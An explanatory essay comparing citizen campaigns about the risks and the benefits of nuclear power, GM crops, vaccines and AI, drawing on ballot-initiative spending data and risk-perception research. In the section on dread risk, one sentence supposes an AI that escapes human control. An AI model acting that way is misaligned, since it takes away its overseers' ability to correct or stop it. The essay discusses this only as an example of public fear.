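# Why Organized Advocacy About Risks Outpaces Advocacy About Benefits in New Technologies

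## Two kinds of advocacy and four technologies

Some organized campaigns warn of the harm a new technology may do, and others try to secure its potential benefits. In the disputes over nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops, vaccines and artificial intelligence (AI), citizens' groups have formed readily to warn of harm but seldom to demand benefits. Companies and governments have done most of the promoting, usually with far more money than these groups.

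Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station on the California coast, has one citizens' group opposing it and another supporting it, and both call themselves mothers. The older group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, began in 1969, when a young mother wrote to the local newspaper asking people who grieved over the Vietnam War to join her in speaking out. In 1973 the group turned to the reactors being built nearby and won the right to oppose them in the federal licensing case. It has since fought the plant's owner, the utility Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), over licences, earthquake safety, emergency plans and radioactive waste. According to its *About Us* page, the group is run entirely by volunteers and has no compulsory membership fee.

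Mothers for Nuclear formed 43 years after that turn to the reactors. Heather Hoff (Heather Matteson in some accounts) and Kristin Zaitz, who worked at the plant, started the group on Earth Day 2016 after learning that PG&E did not intend to renew the licence, as Hoff recounts in the University of Colorado's *Heather Hoff*, a speaker's biography. They chose the name in reference to the older group. They also planned a march, but PG&E announced the closure that June and the marchers, many of them coworkers, dropped out. "It was like a gut punch," Zaitz told Mustang News, a student newspaper. So even this group formed because a reactor was about to close, not to get one built.

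### What counts as advocacy

*Risk advocacy* is organized effort to get the public or government to act on a technology's hazards, whether or not the hazards are real. *Benefit advocacy* is organized effort to get a technology approved, funded or used for the good it may do. Both include lawsuits and letters to legislators as well as marches. In *Community and Life-Chances*, the sociologist Jost Halfmann (1999) used the term "risk movements" for social movements that specialize in technological and environmental hazards and also hope to remake society. Risk advocacy is broader because it also includes single-issue citizens' groups and professional lobbies.

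*Commercial promotion* is benefit advocacy paid for by firms that sell the technology. It should be counted separately because a firm will advertise and lobby for as long as sales repay the cost, which tells us very little about whether users, patients or citizens want the product enough to organize for it. Combining it with citizen advocacy would make the benefit side look strong almost everywhere and hide the shortage of citizens on that side. Firms and citizens can also disagree, as in 2016, when PG&E wanted to shut Diablo Canyon and two of its own employees campaigned to keep it open.

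The two can be hard to tell apart. In Mothers for Nuclear's *Q&A*, the founders deny running an industry front group or trying to save their jobs, and say they do not speak for their employer. But the group's *Features and Mentions* page lists it as a founding member of an advocacy council of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association. Reuters, in a passage the group reproduces under the title *Pro-nuclear campaign helps keep the lights on*, described PG&E as "quietly tolerant" of Hoff's activism. None of this disproves the founders' denial. They say that nobody asked them to start, and they seek donations to cover travel and editing. By their account, the group is benefit advocacy with close industry ties, and anyone counting such groups should record those ties.

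Both kinds of advocacy usually pursue a *collective good*, an outcome that reaches everyone in a group whether or not they helped bring it about. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject uses cleaner air as its example. A *collective bad* is a harmful outcome that is shared in the same way, such as fallout over a whole county.

*Free riding* means leaving others to pay for a collective good that one will enjoy anyway. *The Free Rider Problem*, the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the reasoning behind it. If enough other people contribute, a person gets the good without paying, and if they don't, one more contribution won't secure it, so the person is better off not paying in either case. David Hume observed in 1739–40 that the problem is worse in larger groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, but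 among a thousand, each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The temptation is the same for a resident who fears a meltdown and for one who wants carbon-free electricity. Free riding by itself therefore explains why most people join no group, but not why those who do join cluster on one side.

An *incumbent* is a firm or trade that could lose business to a new technology or a new entrant. For example, the owner of a gas-fired power station is an incumbent when someone proposes a nuclear reactor nearby.

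### The four technologies

**Nuclear power** had government backing from the start. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers to expect electricity "too cheap to meter". Strauss said he was speaking for himself, according to Wellock's *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase by the US nuclear regulator's own historian. Opponents feared accidents, radiation and waste that nobody knew where to put. Police arrested 47 people at a blockade of the Diablo Canyon plant in California in 1977, and more than 40,000 people rallied against Diablo Canyon in June 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, according to PBS SoCal's *Across the Blue Line*. Governments, utilities, reactor builders and professional bodies such as the American Nuclear Society still do most of the advocacy for nuclear power. The technology's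 position in 2026 is mixed. GRS's *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026), an overview by a German reactor-safety organization, counts 415 operating reactors and reports that nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at 17.5 percent in 1996. Output reached a record in 2025 but supplied only about 9 percent of the world's electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026). Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023, while Belgium lifted its ban on new ones in May 2025. Half of the capacity under construction is in China, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

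**GM crops** came mostly from private firms. Seed companies, especially Monsanto, promised farmers easier weed control and smaller losses to insects, and scientists also raised the prospect of more nutritious staple foods. Environmental organizations such as Greenpeace led the opposition, joined by organic growers and some consumer groups. Their concerns went beyond food safety. Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks of Technology?* notes that studies have found GM crops generally safe for most people to eat, then lists objections that such studies cannot resolve: heavier use of pesticides on crops bred to tolerate them, the effect on traditional farming communities, corporate control of the food supply by a few firms, and Pope Francis's view that genetic modification intrudes on God's domain. Most of the support the public heard came from the companies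 and from scientists who agreed with them about safety. Farmers who liked the seed could buy it without campaigning for it. In 2026 GM varieties still cover most of the soy and maize land in the United States, Brazil and Argentina, while European Union farmers grow almost none.

**Vaccines**, like reactors, had early state promotion. Parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales in 1853, and opponents soon formed leagues against the compulsion. A vaccine protects the person who takes it and, if enough people take it, many who do not, so part of its benefit is a collective good. Health ministries, doctors' associations and manufacturers speak for vaccination. Groups that oppose it draw heavily on parents, some of whom believe a vaccine injured their child. Their best-known modern alarm dates from 1998, when Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study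 of 12 children suggesting that the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine was linked to autism. Much larger studies found no link, and the journal later retracted the paper. Routine childhood vaccination remains policy in nearly every country in 2026, but Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent critic who had led the campaign group Children's Health Defense, became US health secretary in February 2025.

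**AI** promises faster science, better medicine and cheaper work of many kinds. People fear lost jobs, fraud, biased decisions and machines that humans can no longer control. The dispute is unusual because the same companies argue both sides. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading developers, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Such warnings may be sincere, advertising for the product's power, or a bid for rules that smaller rivals could not afford. They count as risk advocacy in each case, because the definition depends on what a campaign asks for, not who runs it. Researchers, trade unions, artists and parents have also raised alarms, while investors and governments seeking growth have joined the firms in promising benefits. By 2026 AI had come into everyday use and grown large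 enough to affect the prospects of nuclear power. *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the head of the UN's nuclear agency named AI data centers among the reasons for that forecast.

These histories suggest one reason for the shortage of benefit groups. People who approve of a technology have no need to organize when a ministry is already building reactors or paying for vaccines, or a company is already selling the seed. Mothers for Nuclear is consistent with this explanation, since it formed only after the plant's owner had given up on the plant. A low number of benefit groups may therefore reflect satisfaction, or free riding on a government, as easily as indifference.

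### Advocacy and the size of the risk

More advocacy about a risk does not show that the risk is either exaggerated or large. Coal-fired electricity has caused far more direct deaths than nuclear electricity, yet, according to Scientific American, hardly anyone is afraid of coal plants. Evidently, something other than the number of deaths determines what people campaign against. Calm among experts is also weak evidence that a risk is small. The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill named complacency among executives, engineers and officials as a major cause.

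*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner that the European Environment Agency published in 2013, is the best attempt to count false alarms. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators of acting on a nonexistent danger. They checked each case against reviews by international panels, national agencies or, failing those, the scientific literature. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases met both conditions: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize. About a third of the 88 were real risks, including acid rain, and the science on another third was still unsettled.

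Finding four false alarms out of 88 cases doesn't tell us how often campaigners are wrong, because Hansen and Tickner left out scares on which no regulator acted, including the one about MMR and autism. They also set a strict standard of proof, so doubtful cases weren't counted as false. And false alarms can lead to deaths, as the response to swine flu did in 1976. But the count does show that a warning isn't necessarily false just because critics call it a scare.

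### Four explanations

The imbalance has three competing explanations and a fourth based on approval rules. All four can be true at once, but each predicts something different.

**Psychology.** People tend to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, and they resent hazards that others impose on them. In Halfmann's account, an executive who approves a reactor has weighed and accepted a risk, while a neighbour who had no part in the decision sees a danger. Calestous Juma's book *Innovation and its enemies* adds that people suspect a few will collect the benefits while the risks spread to many. If psychology is the main cause, warnings should attract more supporters than promises for almost any technology, whoever pays for the campaign.

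The funding explanation is that advocacy groups exist where donors will support them, and that donors prefer warnings. If so, campaigning should grow and shrink with grants and gifts. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace doesn't fit this explanation well, because it has relied on volunteers for more than fifty years, although it also has to raise money for its legal work.

**Incumbent interests.** A firm that stands to lose from a new technology has reason to fund efforts to spread fear of it, or at least to repeat other people's warnings. Alarm should then be greatest where an established business has the most to lose, and slight where the technology threatens nobody's sales.

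**Approval rules.** Licensing hearings, lawsuits and votes give opponents ways to act and something definite to win. Approval rules can also shape a group's membership. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace says most of its members must live within 50 miles of Diablo Canyon for the group to keep its legal standing to intervene in licensing decisions.

A *veto point* is a stage at which one refusal stops a project, and Diablo Canyon still faces one. In 2022 California postponed the plant's closure until 2030. Federal regulators renewed its licences to 2045 in April 2026, but operating beyond 2030 also requires the state's consent (Santibañez-Molina, 2026, *Local, state officials urge CA lawmakers to extend Diablo Canyon operations beyond 2030*). That August the American Nuclear Society urged legislators to grant it before their session ended (*Extending Operations of Diablo Canyon Power Plant*,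 2026). Environmental groups objected on grounds of safety and cost, and complained that the plant causes wind and solar power to be wasted (Yamamura, 2026, *Environmental Orgs Sound Alarm on Extending Diablo Canyon's Operations into 2045*). Governor Gavin Newsom had already said he would leave the decision to his successor (Velie, 2026, *Newsom won't extend Diablo Canyon operations past 2030*). This suited the plant's opponents, because the plant will close in 2030 unless the state makes a new decision.

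## Which side is larger, by members, money and results

Which side is larger depends on whether one counts citizens' groups and their members, protest and other volunteer work, money spent, or policy won. In the American fight over nuclear power in the 1970s, neither side led on all of these measures. Opponents of reactors drew larger crowds. In the biggest vote, the industry's side spent about three times as much as its opponents and won by two to one. Even so, the country never built the hundreds of further reactors that its leaders had promised.

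### Crowds and members

Marches against nuclear power drew very large crowds. *Anti-nuclear movement*, a page from the Canadian social movement archive Connexions, lists protests of up to 200,000 people in Bilbao, Spain, in July 1977 and 200,000 in New York after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In 1981, about 100,000 people protested against the Brokdorf plant near Hamburg and were met by 10,000 police. These round figures are guesses, but the crowds would be impressive even at half the size. The pro-nuclear group Mothers for Nuclear, by contrast, could not keep its marchers.

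Membership is harder to count because some of the most effective groups had no members in the usual sense. One was the Clamshell Alliance, which formed in 1976 to stop a plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. According to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, it consisted mostly of local committees that ran education projects and also campaigned against other reactors. The rest were "affinity groups" that people set up for one action and then dissolved. A small staff in Portsmouth handled planning and fundraising. The alliance still drew more than 20,000 people to a legal three-day rally in June 1978, by the count in the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Clamshell Alliance campaigns against Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant, New Hampshire, 1976-1989*, and activists elsewhere copied its structure after Three Mile Island. Most people at the rally would not have appeared on a membership roll,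 and fewer of them did the work between rallies.

Counting organizations by name has the opposite fault, because it can lead researchers to mistake commercial promotion for citizen advocacy about benefits. The committee that fought California's nuclear initiative in 1976 called itself Citizens for Jobs and Energy, but utilities and reactor builders paid for it. In 2012, food and biotechnology companies campaigned against labels on GM food as the Coalition Against the Deceptive Food Labeling Scheme.

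### The nuclear votes of 1976

Ballot initiatives are laws that citizens propose by petition and voters accept or reject. They allow a better comparison of the two sides than marches do, because in many states both sides must report their finances, and the votes are counted exactly.

California's Proposition 15 came first, in June 1976. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976), a law journal article, explains that the measure set two conditions for nuclear power in the state. Congress would have to lift the federal cap on compensation for a nuclear accident, then $560 million, and two thirds of the state legislature would have to find that reactor safety systems worked and that waste could be stored safely. If the cap remained after a year, existing plants would have to drop to 60 percent of capacity, with deeper cuts each year after the fifth. If neither condition had been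 met, construction of new plants would have stopped in 1979 and the last reactor would have closed by 1987. Supporters called these conditions safeguards, but opponents had some reason to call the measure a shutdown in disguise, because Congress was so unlikely to lift the cap.

State law at first limited what each side could spend. Citizens for Jobs and Energy challenged the limits, and in April the California Supreme Court struck them down as a violation of free speech. Opponents had raised $1.5 million by 3 May, and observers expected much more before the vote, according to an article of the time, Ann Arbor District Library's *Nuclear Power*. The best final figures come from the campaigns' reports to the state. *Corporate campaign spending and initiative outcomes in California* (Thomas, 1988) used them to put spending at $2.5 million for the measure and $8.1 million against in 1986 dollars,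 or roughly $1.3 million and $4.2 million in 1976 dollars. The law journal's figures, $1 million and a "war chest" of $7 million, make the gap look twice as wide, but they date from the summer of the vote and the journal gives no source for them.

Proposition 15 lost with 33 percent of the vote, about 1.95 million to 4.05 million. Six more states voted on nuclear initiatives that November. Colorado's would have required hearings around the state and then a two-thirds vote in each legislative house to approve any new plant, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *1976 Nov 4 General*. It got 29 percent. Arizona's got 30 percent and Ohio's 32 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *1976 ballot measures*. Voters in Montana, Oregon and Washington also rejected their initiatives, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Unleashing Nuclear Power* (1976) described most of the margins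 as two to one.

Bischoff's *Nuclear Power Regulation*, a law review article of the time, suggested that the November measures failed either because their backers had far less money or because voters did not want strict limits on nuclear power. Pacific Gas and Electric, which was not a neutral party, favored the second explanation, concluding in *California's Proposition 15* that voters had found the measure too drastic.

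Thomas's data help somewhat in choosing between them. He compared 32 California initiatives from 1976 to 1986 and found that when opponents spent at least twice as much as supporters, only one measure in 13 passed. When supporters had the same advantage, nine in 13 did. On average, each additional percentage point in the yes side's share of total spending was associated with 0.23 of a percentage point more in yes votes. Proposition 15's backers accounted for 24 percent of the spending on that measure. If the relationship were causal, matching their opponents' spending would have gained them about six points, and they would still have lost, with 39 percent of the vote.

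Meyers (1988), the leading sceptic about the influence of campaign money, reached the same conclusion about this vote. In *A Study of California Initiatives 1976-1986*, he argued that lopsided spending might have changed the result for only four of the 19 measures that failed in those years, and Proposition 15 was not one of them. His funders included Chevron and the state's real-estate agents, which both had reason to welcome the conclusion that money matters little, but the margin on the nuclear vote makes his view of it hard to dispute.

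Marches show how strongly people feel, but they are much weaker evidence of how many agree. In 1976, most voters in seven states preferred to leave nuclear power alone. The anti-nuclear movement could draw large crowds, but it won less than a third of the vote in most of those states.

### What the losing side won

Opponents of nuclear power did better in legislatures than in the initiatives. A week before the June vote on Proposition 15, California's legislature passed three milder laws. These blocked new plants until the federal government had approved technologies for reprocessing used fuel and disposing of waste, and until the state had studied building reactors underground. They exempted plants already running or well under construction. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* suggests that the laws persuaded undecided voters that Proposition 15 was premature. If so, the campaign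 lost the vote partly because it had already influenced the legislature. Vermont had gone further in 1975 by requiring a legislative vote on every new nuclear plant.

Opponents of nuclear power also won when the ballot measure was about electricity bills. In November 1976, 63 percent of Missouri voters backed a ban on charging customers for power plants that were not yet running. Reactors were widely seen as the target because they took so long to build, although the measure did not mention them. Four years later, the Associated Press reporter Mitgang (1980) could name only two major ballot victories for nuclear opponents, this one and a similar measure in Oregon.

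The movement's role in the industry's decline is disputed. Political leaders had once talked of as many as 1,000 American reactors by the end of the century. The Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017) gives the movement much of the credit, or blame, for the country never coming close to that number, and cites the nuclear regulator's historian. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* argues that changes in energy and financial markets had already weakened the industry in the early 1970s, and that the political effort to rescue it provoked the protests.

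The dates favour the second account, at least for the marches. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, utilities deferred construction of 94 plants and cancelled 14 in the second half of 1974, two years before the Clamshell Alliance formed. But the bank also blamed rising costs on procedural delays and design changes arising from the safety dispute. Local groups had been intervening in licensing cases for years by then, so risk advocates may well have hurt the industry before they became a mass movement. The marches themselves probably added less than their size suggests, since the Seabrook plant eventually opened, though with one reactor instead of two.

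### The votes on GM labels

The GM votes were much closer. California's Proposition 37, in November 2012, would have required labels on most genetically engineered food sold in shops. It would also have stopped companies from marketing that food, or other processed food, as "natural", but it would not have banned the food. The argument for it in the state's official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *California General Election*, was about "the right to know what is in the food we eat". Many people might therefore have voted yes because they wanted a label, without thinking the food dangerous. The yes campaign still counts as risk advocacy, because the groups behind it mostly wanted labels to warn shoppers.

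Opponents raised $44 million of the $54.6 million that went into the GMO labelling contest, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *What's in a name?*, which leaves about $10.6 million for the labelling side. Other counts put the opponents' total at $45 million or $46 million. Much of their money came late. They had raised only $11.9 million by that August, nearly $10 million of it since the end of June, according to state filings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Opponents of campaign to require GMO labels raise $12 million*. Monsanto gave $8.1 million in all and DuPont $5.4 million. The labelling side also had business money. Its largest donor after the Organic Consumers Association, which gave $1.7 million, was Mercola.com, a seller of health products, which gave $1.1 million.

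In early October 2012, a poll showed a ballot measure to label genetically engineered foods ahead by 59 percent to 28, according to Common Dreams (2012), a news site that favoured the measure. It lost a month later with 48.6 percent of the vote, or 6,088,713 votes to 6,442,370 in the official count in UC Hastings' *GENETICALLY ENGINEERED FOODS. LABELING* (2012).

Oregon's vote on Measure 92, two years later, was even closer. According to BlueOregon's *Measure 92 Recap* (2014), a post on a political blog, the two sides raised about $29 million, a state record, and nearly $21 million of it went to the campaign against labels. Almost all of the opposition's money came from corporations outside the state. The labelling side had about $8 million and was outspent by more than $12 million. *Oregon certifies recount results* (Cooper, 2014) reported that the measure lost by 837 votes out of 1.5 million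 after a recount. Oregon was the fourth western state to reject labels.

Money probably did decide these two votes. If Thomas's average relationship holds for them, equal spending would have added about seven points to the vote for labels in California and five in Oregon, enough for labels to win both. This estimate is rough because it applies a pattern from the 1970s and 1980s to a later period and treats a correlation as a cause. But the Oregon margin was so small that labels would have won there even if the true effect were a hundredth as large. The votes also meet Meyers's test, since both labelling measures came closer to passing than any of the four he thought money might have defeated. Those four each won between 44 and 47 percent of the vote.

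Money has also been more effective at stopping initiatives than at passing them. Shockley's (1985) research review, *Direct Democracy, Campaign Finance, and the Courts*, reported that between 1954 and 1982 California's voters rejected 13 of 14 initiatives that faced overwhelming opposition money, but also rejected 14 of 22 whose supporters had a large spending advantage. Voters who are unsure can keep things as they are by voting no. In the nuclear and GM votes, the risk advocates were asking for change, so the promoters had the easier job as well as the larger budget. These defeats are therefore not a reliable measure of how risk advocates fare in general.

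Even after these defeats, Congress passed a national disclosure law in 2016, though it let companies use a scannable code instead of words on the package and overrode a stricter Vermont law. Opponents have won far more in the European Union, where farmers grow almost no GM crops.

### Vaccines on Facebook

*The online competition between pro- and anti-vaccination views*, published in Nature in 2020, is the best-known comparison of the two sides of the vaccine dispute. In it, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues mapped the dispute on Facebook during the measles outbreaks of 2019. They treated each Facebook page and its followers as one cluster. Starting from a few pages about vaccines, they followed links between pages and classified the clusters they found as for vaccination, against it, or undecided. The undecided clusters included pages such as parents' associations, which discussed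 vaccines without taking a side.

Johnson and colleagues found 317 pages against vaccination, with 4.2 million followers in total, and 124 in favour, with 6.9 million. The opponents had more than twice as many pages but fewer followers, averaging about 13,000 per page compared with some 56,000 for pages in favour. The remaining 885 pages were undecided and had 74 million followers. Pages against vaccination had many links to the undecided pages, while those in favour were mostly at the edge of the network, connected mainly to each other. The researchers' model of how the pages grow projected that opposition would dominate the network within about ten years.

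The projection deserves less weight than the counts because it assumes that Facebook and its users would keep behaving as they did in 2019, and the Covid-19 pandemic began a few months later. The counts are also limited, since following a page takes one click and a person who follows three pages may be counted three times. A health charity's page can have a large following and no volunteers. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the nuclear dispute, with many small groups on the side of risk and a few large institutions that more people trust on the other.

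There are no election figures for what each side spends on vaccines. But governments buy most of the world's childhood vaccines and pay for campaigns to encourage vaccination, so the promoters almost certainly have far more money. Policy also favors them, although a leading critic of vaccines now runs the US health department.

### What "outpaces" can mean

The table shows which side leads on each measure. "Risk" means risk advocates, and "benefit" means everyone who promotes the technology, including companies and governments.

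| Yardstick | Nuclear power | GM crops | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' groups and members | Risk, though few groups kept rolls | Probably risk | Risk in groups, benefit in followers (Facebook, 2019) |
| Protest and volunteers | Risk, by a wide margin | Probably risk | Unclear |
| Money | Benefit, about 3 to 1 (California, 1976) | Benefit, about 4 to 1 (California, 2012) and 2.5 to 1 (Oregon, 2014) | Benefit, through public budgets |
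| Policy | Mixed: lost the 1976 initiatives, won some state laws | Benefit in the US, risk in the EU | Benefit in nearly every country |

The claim that advocacy about risks outpaces advocacy about benefits holds up only in the first two rows, and best for nuclear power. It is wrong about money in all three disputes, and whether it is right about results depends on the country and on which side had to ask for a change. The narrower pattern that needs explaining is that people with nothing to sell have volunteered to warn about these technologies far more readily than to demand them, even where most of their neighbours voted the other way.

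## How people weigh losses, dread and missing benefits

### Losses and gains

The simplest psychological explanation for the shortage of volunteers to promote benefits is *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. A new technology offers people something they do not yet have and may endanger something they do have, such as their health or a clean river. If they weigh the danger more heavily, a technology with equal benefits and harms will seem to do more harm than good, and campaigners will find it easier to argue against it than for it.

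The usual formula comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992), who asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure sums of money. They fitted a "value function" to the choices, which converts a gain or loss of *x* dollars into a measure of how much it matters to the person:

- for a gain, v(x) = x^0.88
- for a loss, v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88

The exponent, 0.88, means that each extra dollar matters slightly less than the one before, so winning $200 is a little less than twice as good as winning $100. A loss matters 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size, a multiplier called the loss-aversion coefficient.

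Suppose someone loses $100 if a coin lands tails. The smallest prize x for heads that makes the bet worth taking satisfies x^0.88 = 2.25 × 100^0.88, so x = 100 × 2.25^(1/0.88), or about $251. This leaves out probability weighting, the tendency to treat a 50 percent chance as somewhat more or less than that. With the weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the prize rises to about $274. But when they asked the students about this bet, the median answer was only $202. The formula summarizes each student's answers to dozens of gambles, so it need not match the answer to any one gamble. The students also had no money at stake, since they received a flat $25 for taking part.

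Many economists still use 2.25 as the typical value. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. A few very high estimates pull that mean up. The median was 1.69 in an earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021). Brown, Imai and colleagues also describe two narrower reviews. A review of shoppers' choices between brands put the coefficient at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, and a reanalysis of the raw data from 17 articles on gambling experiments put it at 1.31. In the coin toss, a coefficient of 1.31 would lower the required prize from $251 to about $136.

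Some researchers doubt that there is much loss aversion. In 2025, Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed the data from Brown's team, using gambles in which the gains and losses were equal in size and the experimenter had not arranged them in order. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports that the coefficient for these gambles was 1.07, too close to 1 to count as loss aversion. Yechiam has argued against loss aversion for years and is summarizing his own result, but the concern about method is reasonable. If an experiment offers large gains and only small losses, even a person who weighs the two equally may turn down some of the less generous bets and look loss averse. By contrast, *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports a coefficient between 1.25 and 1.45, with little difference between small and large sums.

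A bigger problem is that so many of the participants were students. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) offered a representative sample of 1,000 American adults a coin toss that would win them $10 or lose them $12. Sixty percent took this losing bet, compared with 28 percent of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists had predicted that 30 percent of the general public would take it. Only 39 percent of the adults preferred an even chance of $15 to a sure $5.90, so they were not simply fond of gambling. Across their surveys, Chapman and colleagues classed about half of Americans as "loss tolerant", meaning that these people gave losses less weight than gains.

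That makes it harder to explain public opinion by loss aversion, but it is less of a problem for explaining activism. Loss aversion was more common among people who scored well on cognitive tests, and only 31 percent of college-educated adults under 35 were loss tolerant. If campaign groups draw mainly on educated people, their members could be more loss averse than the general public. This is a guess, because Chapman and colleagues did not study activists.

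Even strong loss aversion would not always favour warnings, because what counts as a loss depends on what people already have. For a town without a reactor, an accident is a possible loss and cheap electricity is a possible gain. Once the reactor has run for thirty years, closing it is a loss too. Loss aversion therefore predicts that benefit advocates will turn up late, when someone is about to take a technology away, as Mothers for Nuclear did. It explains why people defend the status quo, which usually puts new technologies at a disadvantage at first.

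### Dread and unfamiliarity

Loss aversion also treats all losses of the same size alike, and people do not, or they would fear coal plants more than reactors.

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate hazards on several scales: how voluntary each one was, how familiar, how easy to control, and how likely to kill many people at once. Ratings on some scales rose and fell together, so the researchers could reduce them to two main dimensions. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987), the paper that most later researchers cite, calls these dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk is high for a hazard that people see as catastrophic, uncontrollable and imposed on them. Unknown risk is high for one that seems new and poorly understood, with effects that may show up only years later.

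Respondents in an early survey of 30 hazards rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. They rated X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar and less catastrophic.

Gene technology worried people before they could buy GM food. By 1985, Slovic had found that people rated DNA technology, like nuclear power, high on unknown risk and moderately high on dread (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004, *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*).

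**Vaccination** was at the other extreme. Members of the League of Women Voters, one of the groups in the early survey, ranked it the least risky of the 30 hazards and nuclear power the most. The survey took place two decades before the alarm over the MMR vaccine. To a parent who believes that vaccines cause autism, and whose child cannot attend school without them, the risk seems imposed and slow to appear, so vaccination would move up on both dimensions.

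AI came too late for these surveys, so where it would rank is a matter of judgement. It is clearly unfamiliar. How much people dread it probably depends on what kind of AI they have in mind. They choose to use a chatbot and can close it, whereas a machine that escaped human control would fit every part of the definition of dread risk.

This ordering fits the protests fairly well, since nuclear power scored worst and drew the largest crowds of the three older technologies. The ordering fits the number of groups less well. Vaccination seemed harmless to most people in the 1970s, yet its opponents have organized many groups, both before and since. A campaign group needs only a few hundred people who feel strong dread, even if the average person feels none.

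The most persistent critic of this research is the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg. Dread and related ratings had seemed to predict perceived risk almost perfectly, but Sjöberg (2004), in *Gene Technology in the Eyes of the Public and Experts*, objected that the researchers had correlated each hazard's mean ratings across all respondents, which removes the differences between individuals. When others analysed the individual answers, the share of the variation that the ratings explained fell from about 70 percent to about 20 percent. Dread may therefore explain why people in general fear reactors more than X-rays but explain little about why one resident of a town fears the reactor and another does not. Explaining these individual differences matters more for a theory of who volunteers.

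Sjöberg also argued that dread scales had mostly measured how severe people thought an accident would be, which is a belief more than an emotion. In his survey of 469 members of the public and 49 experts, dread and novelty explained little about attitudes to gene technology. Moral views and the feeling that the technology interfered with nature explained more.

### Liking a technology first

The riskier people think a technology is, the less benefit they tend to see in it. One might expect the opposite, since society would be unlikely to tolerate dangerous technologies that weren't useful. Researchers have found this pattern for nuclear energy, GM food and carbon capture, among others, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024).

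Slovic's explanation is the *affect heuristic*, in which people first like or dislike a technology, then judge both its risk and its benefit to match. Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson tested this in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (2000). They gave people information about only the risk or only the benefit of a technology, then asked about the other. People who read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risk, although they had learned nothing new about the risk. In a separate experiment, the link between the two judgements grew stronger when people had to answer quickly, as one would expect if they were relying on a feeling.

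Efendić and colleagues repeated the information experiment with larger samples in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* and mostly got the same result. The one exception was that telling people a technology's benefits were small did not make them think it riskier.

Sjöberg objects to the word "affect". He argues that these studies measured attitudes and called them emotions, and that everyone already knew that people who oppose a technology also rate it as risky. Emotion played a very marginal part in his own data, so he attributes views about gene technology to ideological convictions. His objection is fair, but either way, someone who already dislikes a technology will be hard to win over with safety statistics.

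Under the affect heuristic, a vivid benefit should make a technology seem safer, just as a vivid accident makes it seem less useful. The heuristic therefore gives risk advocates an advantage only when people hear bad news first or when it makes a stronger impression than good news.

### Acting, failing to act, and trust

People also show *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. Vaccination is an obvious place to look for it, because a parent must choose between causing a small risk and allowing a larger one. In *Reluctance to vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. They asked how many vaccine deaths people would accept and still vaccinate their own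 child.

Anyone who cared only about the child's survival would accept up to nine vaccine deaths. Most people set the limit well below that, and among those who were reluctant the average was about five. They would accept about twice the risk of a child dying if the cause was the flu rather than the vaccine. Reluctance increased when Ritov and Baron said that the vaccine killed only children with a hidden susceptibility for which there was no test, even though the overall chance of death was the same.

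Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. For *Omission bias and pertussis vaccination* (1994), Asch and colleagues surveyed readers of a parenting magazine and found more omission bias among parents who had not vaccinated their children against whooping cough, so the bias does seem related to real decisions. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003), Connolly and Reb attributed the original result to how the questions were asked, and found little sign of a general bias when they asked differently. Baron and Ritov responded in 2004 with new experiments that found the bias again. It is probably real for some people but weaker than the 1990 figures imply.

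Omission bias is better suited than dread to explaining opposition to vaccines, since people can show it without thinking that vaccination is very dangerous. It also makes it harder to advocate for the benefits of other technologies. People can blame the maker when a product harms someone, but when a patient dies for lack of a treatment that nobody approved, they can usually blame only the disease.

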